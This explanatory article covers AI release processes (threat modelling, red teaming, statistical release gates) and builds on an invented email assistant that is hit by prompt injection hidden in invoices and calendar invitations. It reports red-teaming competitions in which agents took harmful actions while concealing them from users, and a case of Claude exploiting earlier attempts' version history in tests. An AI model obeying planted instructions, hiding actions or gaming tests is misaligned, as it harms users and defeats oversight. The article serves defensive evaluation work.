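# Integrating red teaming, threat modelling and statistical release gates in AI release processes

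## The steps between a trained model and its release

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Gemini consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, which its developer adjusts during training until the model answers well. Nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading those numbers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) contrasts a trained model with a script or a configuration file, whose behaviour a programmer can work out by reading it. To find out whether a model will leak a password, a developer has to run it. Before release, the developer therefore writes down what could go wrong (threat modelling), has people and programs search for failures (red teaming), and runs fixed tests whose results can stop the release (release gates).

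Software engineers used release gates first. They run automated tests on each new version of a program and hold it back if any test fails. This works well when the program always does the same thing with the same input and its faults produce error messages. Neither is guaranteed with learned systems. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a degraded AI system keeps running and returns plausible answers, so the gate has to check the content of many answers for failures.

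Developers test the *release candidate*, which is the exact version of a model, with its instructions, tools and safeguards, that they propose to release. (A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the chance of harm, such as a trained refusal, a filter, monitoring or restricted access.) The version must be exact because changes around the model alter what users get, so a test of an earlier assembly is, strictly, a test of a different system. A filter blocks or rewrites answers. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision saves memory but can make the model less accurate. Cesarano and Monperrus note that even the software that runs the model on its chips can change results while the model file stays the same.

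### An invented example: the email assistant

A hypothetical email assistant can read a user's mail, open attachments and send messages in the user's name once the user connects a mailbox. When the user asks it to deal with the week's invoices, it opens the messages, reads the attached files and writes replies.

Strangers can get text into the assistant's input. Anyone who knows the user's email address can send an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, instructing the assistant to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address. The model receives both the user's request and the attacker's line as text, and may act on both. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

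An assistant like this is an *agent*, a model that acts through tools over several steps. Testing an agent means checking what it did, so a tester of the email assistant has to look in the outbox. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that answers politely while it sends data out through a tool, which a test of its text would miss. An agent's words and actions can also differ when no attacker is present. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that announces a booking, where the test is whether the reservation exists in the database.

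### The usual order of steps

Developers do not all follow the same order, and most repeat some of the steps. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, summarises its process. Once OpenAI has a candidate model, it tests it on stored datasets, has in-house experts talk to it, and runs safety evaluations. It adds red teaming for its most capable models and for risky new product features, and then tries the candidate on a small number of users.

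For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a longer sequence in which the agent's freedom and the stakes rise together. The team replays known failures, runs stress tests in simulation, and then red teams the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where its tools can do no outside harm. The agent then runs in a "shadow" stage with read-only access. After that, the team makes a small live release with fast rollback, followed by continuous monitoring.

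Work on the email assistant would start with a *threat model*, written before there was anything to test. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm through the system, by which steps, and how severe the harm would be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) begins its red-teaming process at this step, with questions about the attacker's access and aim. The attacker may only be able to type as a user, or may also be able to plant text in what a tool returns or write to the agent's memory. The aim may be to steal data, redirect the agent, or put it out of service. One entry for the assistant might describe a stranger with no access to the account who sends an attachment with hidden instructions, which leads the assistant to forward private mail when it opens the attachment. The entry would rate the severity as high because nobody can take back the forwarded mail.

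The team then picks a candidate and runs its *fixed evaluation suite* on it. The suite is a versioned set of test cases with fixed scoring rules, and the team runs it the same way on every candidate. In the invented example, it holds 400 stored mailboxes, each with one booby-trapped message and one ordinary request from the user. A *grader*, which can be a person, a program or an AI model, decides whether each run counts as a failure. A short program can check whether the assistant sent anything to the attacker's address, but the team needs a person or another model to judge whether a reply to a real colleague gave away too much.

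The next step is *red teaming*, open-ended adversarial testing in which people or programs look for failures not yet on any list. A tester might find that the assistant ignores hidden text in an invoice but obeys the same text in a calendar invitation. The record of that failure is a *finding*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* has programs generate attacks in bulk and human specialists look for the ones that programs miss, particularly attacks that take several steps. It also asks reviewers to examine the agent's tool calls and memory use, for the reason given in the outbox example.

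Findings lead to new safeguards. For the calendar attack, the team could train the model further, filter invitations, or require the user's confirmation before any message goes to a new address. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of current practice, divides safeguards against extreme misuse into changes to the model (filtering its training data, training it further) and controls on its use (monitoring, restricting access). Pre-release evaluations help developers choose among them. In a recent case, described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company concluded after further evaluations that its Astra model met its "Critical" *capability threshold* for cybersecurity. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model that OpenAI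 placed at the Critical level.

The team treats a repaired candidate as a new one and tests it again. The retest has to cover old attacks as well as the new one, since an edit to the assistant's instructions that fixes one vulnerability may reintroduce another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends turning every discovered attack into an automatic test and requiring each new deployment to pass the whole collection, called a *regression suite*. The retest should also include harmless requests, because Anthropic's engineers warn that one-sided tests produce one-sided systems. If the grader looked only for leaks, an assistant that refuses to open any attachment would score perfectly on the 400 invented mailboxes.

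The next step is deciding whether to release the candidate. A *release gate* is a rule, set by the team before testing, for which results allow a release and which block it. For example, a hypothetical gate for the assistant blocks the release if the candidate forwards private mail in more than 2 of the 400 mailboxes. Cesarano and Monperrus class the gate's settings (its tests, thresholds and rollout policy) as a component of the software system like any other. The team should therefore record the loosening of a threshold just as it records a change to the model.

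Decisions about the most serious risks depend on human judgment as well as rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Before making a recommendation, the group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and assesses the remaining risk, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

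Developers often release an approved candidate in a *staged rollout*, first to a small share of users, with set conditions for widening or reversing the release. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use, and failures that users report are also findings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and retracting an agent.

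These steps put most of the checking just before public release, which may be too late for some risks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A model that writes code inside the company can do damage there before anyone has proposed to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes precautions that start during research, with models confined to sandboxes. They continue through a period of internal use, with alignment tests and close monitoring, before external release.

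### Tests that block and tests that only track

A test result can stop a release only if someone has decided beforehand that it may, and many results cannot. In its 2025 account, OpenAI said that its blocking evaluations were mostly about direct harm by a malicious user, and that it used tests of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception more to track overall progress. Similarly, the table of gates in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* has one column for mandatory thresholds and another for diagnostic measures that the team tries to improve.

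Both kinds appear in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the public document that accompanied that model. For child safety, the model had to satisfy "required launch thresholds", which expert teams had drawn up, and it did. For several other automatic safety tests, the document gives only the difference from the previous model, Gemini 3.5 Flash:

| Automatic test | Change from the previous model (points) | Direction |
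|---|---|---|
| Safety of text answers | −1.35 | better |
| Safety across several languages | −5.45 | better |
| Safety of answers about images | 0 | unchanged |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.25 | slightly worse |
| Tone of refusals | −3.31 | worse |

Google DeepMind released the model despite the drop in tone, which it judged not to affect overall safety. Its staff had also read the flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either grading errors or not egregious. This is a reasonable way to use a tracking test, but a comparison with the previous model does not show whether either model is good enough, since a candidate can improve on a bad predecessor and still fail far too often.

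Some tests only track a quality rather than block a release, partly because qualities such as tone have no agreed threshold that a gate could use. Scores also vary a little by chance, so a team with hundreds of blocking tests would regularly hold back good candidates. However, nobody has to act on the result of a tracking test. OpenAI has since turned some of its tracking tests into blocking ones, and has committed to treating hallucination, deception and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even where the evidence is a proxy measurement or testers' judgement. For the email assistant, the leak test would block, and a score for how natural its replies sound would probably only track.

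### The same input can pass and then fail

A language model produces text piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same email can therefore diverge after a few words. The divergence grows in an agent, because an early choice, such as whether to open an attachment, changes what the model reads next.

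A model can pass a test case on one run and fail it on the next, so a single run reveals little about its failure rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden instruction makes an email assistant leak data in 1 run out of 50. A single test run will come out clean 98% of the time, and twenty runs will all come out clean about two times in three. If users then receive 100,000 messages containing that instruction, about 2,000 of them will cause a leak. Engineers can often treat a passed test of an ordinary program as settled until someone changes the code, but a model's pass is only one random sample, so it makes more sense to estimate how often the release candidate fails.

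The chance that an agent succeeds every time falls as the number of runs grows. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of succeeding three times in a row. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for security testing of AI systems, cites an earlier finding that most such frameworks for language models treat each run as an isolated event, even though outputs vary randomly and results should be pooled over many runs.

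Repeated runs help only if each one starts from the same clean state. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history from earlier attempts. Anyone testing the email assistant would have to restore the mailbox before every run, or the assistant might find its earlier replies.

### Why no single part is enough

Suppose a red team reports twelve ways to make the email assistant leak. The developer has learned of twelve flaws but still doesn't know how often users will trigger them, because the testers chose inputs they expected to cause trouble, and the count depends on their skill and how many days they had. Finding no flaws would also be hard to interpret, since the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

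The fixed suite does give a rate, because the team runs the same cases on every candidate and counts the results, but that rate applies only to those cases. A candidate that never leaks on 400 mailboxes full of doctored invoices may still leak on the first doctored calendar invitation, and the team could not tell this from the score. Anthropic's engineers say that automatic tests can create false confidence when they do not match the way people really use the product.

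A team uses a threat model to work out that leaked mail matters more than a clumsy greeting, and that a stranger's attachment is a likely route for an attack. Even an excellent threat model contains no measurements, so the team can't learn from it whether the candidate leaks mail once in ten attempts or once in a million.

Current release documents for the most capable models put these parts side by side. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) covers threat modelling, then an assessment against capability thresholds, then additional fixed tests and testing by outsiders. Anthropic compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from safety engineering. Every layer has holes, but the next layer can stop a failure that gets through the one before it.

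The comparison holds only if the holes are in different places, and here the layers depend on one another. If the threat model for the email assistant leaves out calendar invitations, the people building the test suite will probably write no cases for them, and a red team briefed from the same document may not try them either. Monitoring could still catch the leak, but only after it had affected a user.

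## Threat modelling and the allowed failure rate

The hypothetical release gate for the email assistant blocks any candidate that forwards private mail in more than 2 of 400 mailboxes. The team should be able to explain why it chose 2 rather than 20. In its threat model, it starts from the harm and works out who would attack, how often the assistant would encounter an attack, and how many leaks the company would accept. The team uses these answers to set an *allowed failure rate*, the highest failure rate on a stated kind of input at which release is acceptable.

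### From a possible harm to a test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that AI developers adapted threat modelling from computer security and national security. It advises companies to write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the weakness, the technique, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. It then advises them to look for bottlenecks, the stages at which an attacker most needs help, and to reuse the scenarios as test cases.

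For the email assistant, the actor is the stranger without access to the account, and the asset, meaning the thing worth protecting, is the user's private mail. The path has five steps:

1. The stranger sends a message with a hidden instruction.
2. The message gets past the spam filter.
3. The user asks for something that leads the assistant to open the message.
4. The assistant obeys the instruction.
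5. The private mail leaves the account before a safeguard or the user stops it.

The attack fails if any step fails, so any step could be the bottleneck. Sending a message costs almost nothing, so step 1 will stop few people. The spam filter may stop many, but it may belong to another company, and attackers can reword a message until it gets through. Step 3 depends on users' habits. Steps 4 and 5 are the ones to test, because the team can repeat them as often as it likes before release, on stored mailboxes with the safeguards switched on, and can improve the result by adding safeguards.

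The team also has to define the inputs, because a failure rate can't be interpreted without knowing which inputs it covers. Here the inputs are messages that contain a planted instruction and that the assistant has opened while doing an ordinary task. The description should list the formats (message text, attached files, calendar invitations) and the languages that users write in, and state what it excludes, such as attacks by users on their own assistant.

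### Calculating the rate

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant reads ten million messages a month and that 1 in 10,000 contains a planted instruction. That makes 1,000 exposures a month. If the company can tolerate at most 10 leaks a month, the calculation is a single division:

allowed failure rate = tolerable leaks ÷ (messages × share with a planted instruction) = 10 ÷ (10,000,000 × 1/10,000) = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

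The gate has to be stricter than 1%, because a candidate's measured failure rate on a few hundred cases can differ from its true rate by chance.

The least certain number is the share of messages that contain a planted instruction. Nobody has seen the product's traffic before release, so the team would have to guess from spam statistics or from a similar product, and the guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The table shows the effect of an error that large.

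| Share of messages with a planted instruction (invented) | Exposures a month | Failure rate that gives 10 leaks | Leaks a month at a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

An error in the estimated number of attacks throws off the allowed failure rate by the same factor. If attacks are ten times as common as the team thought, a candidate that just meets the 1% requirement will leak mail 100 times a month. If they are ten times rarer, the team may have spent weeks repairing a candidate that was already good enough. Leaked mail is worse than unnecessary repairs, so I expect a careful team to use the high end of its estimated range.

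The tolerable number of leaks cannot be measured. Someone with the authority to accept harm to users on the company's behalf has to choose it and sign off on it. Setting this number also makes the allowed failure rate depend on the size of the product. If the assistant grows to a hundred million messages a month and the company still tolerates only 10 leaks, the allowed rate drops to 0.1%, even though the model has not changed.

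An average failure rate can hide a weakness to one attack format. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 monthly attacks use invoices, which succeed 0.5% of the time, and 100 use calendar invitations, which succeed 5% of the time. The assistant then leaks an average of 9.5 times a month, just under the limit of 10. If attackers notice this and all switch to invitations, the same assistant leaks 50 times a month. Where attackers can choose the format, the team should set a limit for each format as well as for the total.

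The rate at which the assistant wrongly refuses to open harmless mail needs its own limit. At 1% of the 9,999,000 clean messages, it would fail its users almost 100,000 times a month.

### Finding the paths: attack surfaces

The calculation covers one path, so the team also needs a way to find the others. Security engineers do this by mapping the *attack surface*, all the places where an outsider can get something into or out of a system. With STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, they check each part of the system for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The planted instruction involves spoofing, because the stranger's text passes for the user's request; information disclosure, because private mail gets out; and elevation of privilege, because someone who could only send mail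 to the account can now send mail from it.

Engineers can also work from lists of known attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods used by real intruders, and ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems. OWASP, a software security foundation, ranks common weaknesses. Its 2025 list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first and also includes "excessive agency", which means giving a system more power than its job requires. After reading that entry, the email assistant's team might remove its ability to write to unknown addresses, which would eliminate the attack path without any testing.

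These methods suit the email assistant well because the attacker is a person and the system's parts are known, but they suit other AI risks less well. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that security engineers designed the methods for human attackers whose techniques change slowly. The methods do not cover an AI system that attacks on its own initiative, and they do not trace how a particular ability of a model makes a particular attack possible.

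### Finding the paths: severe harm and capability thresholds

Developers of the most capable models also worry about harm to people who never use the product, such as the victims of a biological attack planned with a model's help. They analyse these risks by working backwards from the harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then defining "critical capability levels", the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause it. Most company policies surveyed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contain capability thresholds of this kind.

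A developer tests ability because it can measure little else on these paths. It cannot find out by experiment how many groups want to build a weapon or whether they could get the materials. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lists measurability as one of five conditions for tracking a risk closely. The harm must also have a plausible causal path, be severe, be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework listed nuclear and radiological threats only as a subject for further research, partly because much of the necessary information is classified.

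OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 sets out the results of such an analysis as three tiers for each kind of risk. OpenAI (2026) published it to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The tiers, in shortened form, are:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Help comparable to public resources, or technical help with known attack methods | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal |
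| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Enables novices with basic technical training to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes multi-step tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex work; can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion |

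The biological entry in Tier 2 follows the same steps as the email example. The actor is a novice with some technical training, and the harm is an attack with a known agent. The bottleneck is expertise, since OpenAI's examples for this tier describe help that resembles talking to a specialist and lets the novice troubleshoot successfully. The link to test is therefore the model's ability to give that help.

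OpenAI sets in advance the level of performance on stand-in tests that would indicate that a model may have reached a tier. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, because users may later find better ways to draw it out. A model that reaches a tier may still be released if its safeguards bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. Judging this requires measuring how often the safeguards fail, but OpenAI gives no figure for the acceptable level of risk.

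OpenAI acknowledges that its tiers are incomplete. It has none yet for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which it thinks monitoring after release may address better than testing before release. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory. The company's documents also define severe harm differently. The 2026 framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

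Google DeepMind has a similar structure. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, and it sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and with recommendations for the whole industry, and asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low.

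The three companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. For novices making known weapons, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best models of 2023. The same model could therefore add much more help relative to one baseline than to another.

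### Why many thresholds have no number

The division that worked for the email assistant does not work for a biological attack. Nobody knows how many people would try in a given year, the developer cannot carry out the last steps of the attack path, and no company would publicly endorse a tolerable number of attacks. So developers describe the threshold in words. Jackson and colleagues think a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right danger but is too vague to enforce consistently.

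Readers could take one phrase in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research to mean either doubling the speed of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers, which is a much weaker condition. Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the speed of progress. In the current policy's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, so a year at double the rate would bring about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), equal to two normal years of growth.

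However, a number does not remove the need for judgement. Anthropic concedes in the same policy that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company determined that it had met the research threshold. The company based this decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

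### Attempts to calculate severe risks

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to replace verbal thresholds with estimates of damage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one they multiplied four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

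In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success, which adds up to $20 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 30 each and the chance of success to 10%, the damage triples to $60 million. The researchers calculated the chance of success by splitting each attack into steps from the ATT&CK catalogue and multiplying together each step's chance of success, given that the previous step had succeeded.

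The researchers first estimated every factor for attackers without AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve security tasks up to a given difficulty, using tasks from two public benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts answered for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in the range, discussed their reasons, and then answered again. The researchers sampled repeatedly at random from the resulting distributions to get a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

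Estimating risk with experts is slow. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI reports that the one scenario estimated by experts took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), divided a scenario into six parts and estimated only one of them.

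In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. In the other two, it was lower. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but the researchers also noticed that its ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which pulled the averages down, so part of the decrease may come from the method.

Human experts and a language model both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The choice between experts and a model can therefore introduce a tenfold error, which in the email example meant 100 leaks where the team had planned for 10. Murray and colleagues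 advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and SaferAI has not yet checked them against real incidents.

These models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, which is a problem for release teams. Murray and colleagues left out a factor for safeguards because determined attackers could get around the safeguards available at the time. They note that one could add this factor as another multiplier. A release team would need it to calculate the allowed failure rate for safeguards from the amount of damage considered tolerable.

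In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the experts' median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which release policy would best reduce the risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network can include defences and output the probability of crossing a set limit. Such networks are hard to fill in because an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 rows, and experts have to supply much of it.

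### Objections to the calculations

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a review that found a serious lack of data on rare, costly cyber events, because many victims do not disclose them and attackers do not report their attempts. Jackson and colleagues add that attacks made without AI will become harder to find for comparison.

In the comments on SaferAI's article, a critic addressed as Fabien objects that the models multiply fixed factors and so ignore how attackers and defenders react. More people will attempt an attack if it becomes very profitable, and defenders will spend more if losses mount. Fabien would give experts a full description of the model and ask them directly for the yearly damage, because they can take such reactions into account. He argues that when experts agree on the small questions but disagree on the total, the organisers' formula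 merely hides the disagreement.

SaferAI replied that narrow questions are easier for experts to answer, and that when asked one broad question, each expert may imagine a different scenario. Separate factors also show where the risk comes from. SaferAI accepted that its models are static and treat the factors as independent, and that it had not tested whether its method works better than asking the broad question directly. It would like to use both methods and correct the detailed estimates with the broad ones.

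SaferAI's main precedent is nuclear power. The first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents, in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and the US regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails, whereas Jackson and colleagues stress that nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system.

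For now, the relative results are more useful to a release team than the dollar figures. In the ransomware scenario, attackers without AI failed more often at gaining higher privileges on a computer than at moving to other computers. With the AI of late 2025, the order reversed. Estimated damage also depended much more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores. Results like these can help a team decide which step to test and which benchmark to use, even if the dollar total is wrong by a factor of ten.

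### Revising the threat model

A threat model needs updating whenever someone finds an attack path it lacks. When the red tester discovers that the email assistant obeys instructions in calendar invitations, the team should add the path to the threat model, add invitations to the stated inputs, and ask what else the assistant opens without being told to. The team also needs data from real use to correct its estimate of the number of attacks. If monitoring shows 3,000 planted instructions a month where the team had assumed 1,000, the allowed failure rate falls from 1% to 0.33%, and a candidate that met the old requirement may not meet the new one. An incident can also change the severity rating, for example if one leaked message contains a whole company's passwords.

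The large developers have rules for such revisions. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and may update its risk assessments after incidents. OpenAI reassesses a model if its abilities change materially, if new integrations raise the risk, or after a serious incident. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat it had in mind.

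With a Bayesian network, a team can calculate such updates from new test scores, red-team results and incidents as they arrive. But for the most severe harms, there may be no incidents to learn from. OpenAI notes in its Preparedness Framework that developers may need substantial safeguards against harms that have never happened. For those risks, teams therefore have to update the threat model using only tests and expert argument.

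## Red teaming as a search for unlisted failures

The email assistant's team added calendar invitations to its threat model only because a red tester had tried one. Red testers can follow a hunch and change their approach after every answer. This freedom helps them find failures that nobody has listed, but it makes it hard to estimate a failure rate from their results.

### How a campaign runs

OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans a campaign. Staff first choose what to test, using the threat model, early test results and known problem areas. For each area, they write a starting question about who could harm whom, and how. They then choose testers, decide which model versions the testers will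 get, and write the instructions. The instructions can be open-ended, when the aim is to find new risks, or can name particular threats to try.

Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024, starts from a possible harm and works backwards to the attacks that could cause it. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue that this is more likely to produce findings tied to real risks than starting from a list of attack techniques. In one example, a scammer's email contains a prompt injection that causes the user's email summariser to output a malicious link. The team also plays the part of ordinary users, because a person in distress can get a harmful answer from a chatbot without attacking it.

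The choice of testers depends on the scope. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own, while for DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias in images. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, according to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The email assistant's team might hire a security tester, an accountant who handles invoices, and speakers of each language its users write in.

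The version that testers receive limits what they can learn. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | The model's early abilities and underlying risk | Harder to use, and unlike the product |
| Before release, some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold | Still unlike the product |
| Before release, safeguards in the model and the system | Whether filters and other controls hold | May lack monitoring and action against abusive accounts |
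| Released product | How everything works together | Users are already exposed |

Red teamers could use an early version of the email assistant to test whether the model obeys planted instructions, but they would need the complete release candidate to test whether the mail is sent.

GPT-4o's testers had several months of access to successive versions with more and more safeguards. A long campaign lets the developer fix problems between rounds, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 models. The team then has to retest the early findings on the release candidate.

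OpenAI asks testers to record the exact prompt and answer, the type of problem, a severity rating and the reasons for the rating. Ahmad and colleagues expect that records will need more detail as models call more tools. For the email assistant, a useful record would include the candidate's version, the stored mailbox, every tool call and the contents of the outbox. Testers should also log failed attempts, because without them nobody can tell how hard it was to succeed.

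After the campaign, OpenAI's staff check whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they have to decide what the model should have done. Testers of GPT-4o found, for instance, that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering, and OpenAI built a safeguard and a test for this. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams make the fixes.

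Some findings are still unfixed at launch. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) defines release coverage as the share of identified vulnerabilities that the developer has fixed before a product ships. If the email assistant's team has fixed 34 of 40 findings (invented numbers), its coverage is 85%, and the team has decided to ship with the other six unfixed. If the team doesn't state which findings the figure covers, it could easily inflate the figure by leaving out the ones that are hardest to fix.

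OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026) divides a campaign into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Persistence means keeping access after the first break-in, which an attacker might do with an agent by planting an instruction in its memory. According to a summary of the manual by the security company NeuralTrust, in the last phase the team adds a way to detect each confirmed attack and a regression test for it.

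### Experts, crowds and programs

Experts are most useful where an ordinary tester could not recognise a dangerous answer. Microsoft's team has repeatedly needed specialists to judge answers on subjects such as medicine and chemical weapons, which neither its own staff nor a language model could assess. Skilled testers can also combine weaknesses, as in one Microsoft operation where they used three techniques together to extract private user data. In another operation, they found an outdated video component that could have given an attacker access to internal resources, a flaw that tests of the AI model alone would have missed.

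Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that external red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and that reading harmful material can hurt the testers. Judging answers also takes more knowledge as models improve. A small group of experts can cover only a limited number of topics and languages.

A public competition brings in many more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that ran for a month in spring 2025 on a platform owned by the company Gray Swan. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings such as a medical records office. They competed for $171,800 in prizes, some for the number of successful attacks and others for speed or for being first. AI graders judged the entries, and human experts from the UK and US government institutes could rule on appeals. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 succeeded.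 The organisers kept 4,700 of the successful attacks as a private benchmark.

Planted instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. The organisers also found that attacks which beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and that many needed only small changes to work in other settings.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up competition in late 2025 devoted to planted instructions. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no hint of it in its final answer to the user. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*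 (2026). Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agent software in production use.

Crowds try things that a small team would not think of, but the organisers give up control over where the effort goes. Participants in the follow-up could switch freely between models and scenarios, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A company may also be unwilling to show an unreleased product to hundreds of strangers.

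Programs cost the least per attempt. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a beginner's guide to NVIDIA's open-source scanner, walks the reader through a first scan on hardware they already own. Microsoft's tool PyRIT rewrites prompts, carries out multi-step attacks and scores the answers. Automation also makes it practical to repeat a test enough times to see how often a failure occurs. In a study of gender bias, for example, Microsoft's testers sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

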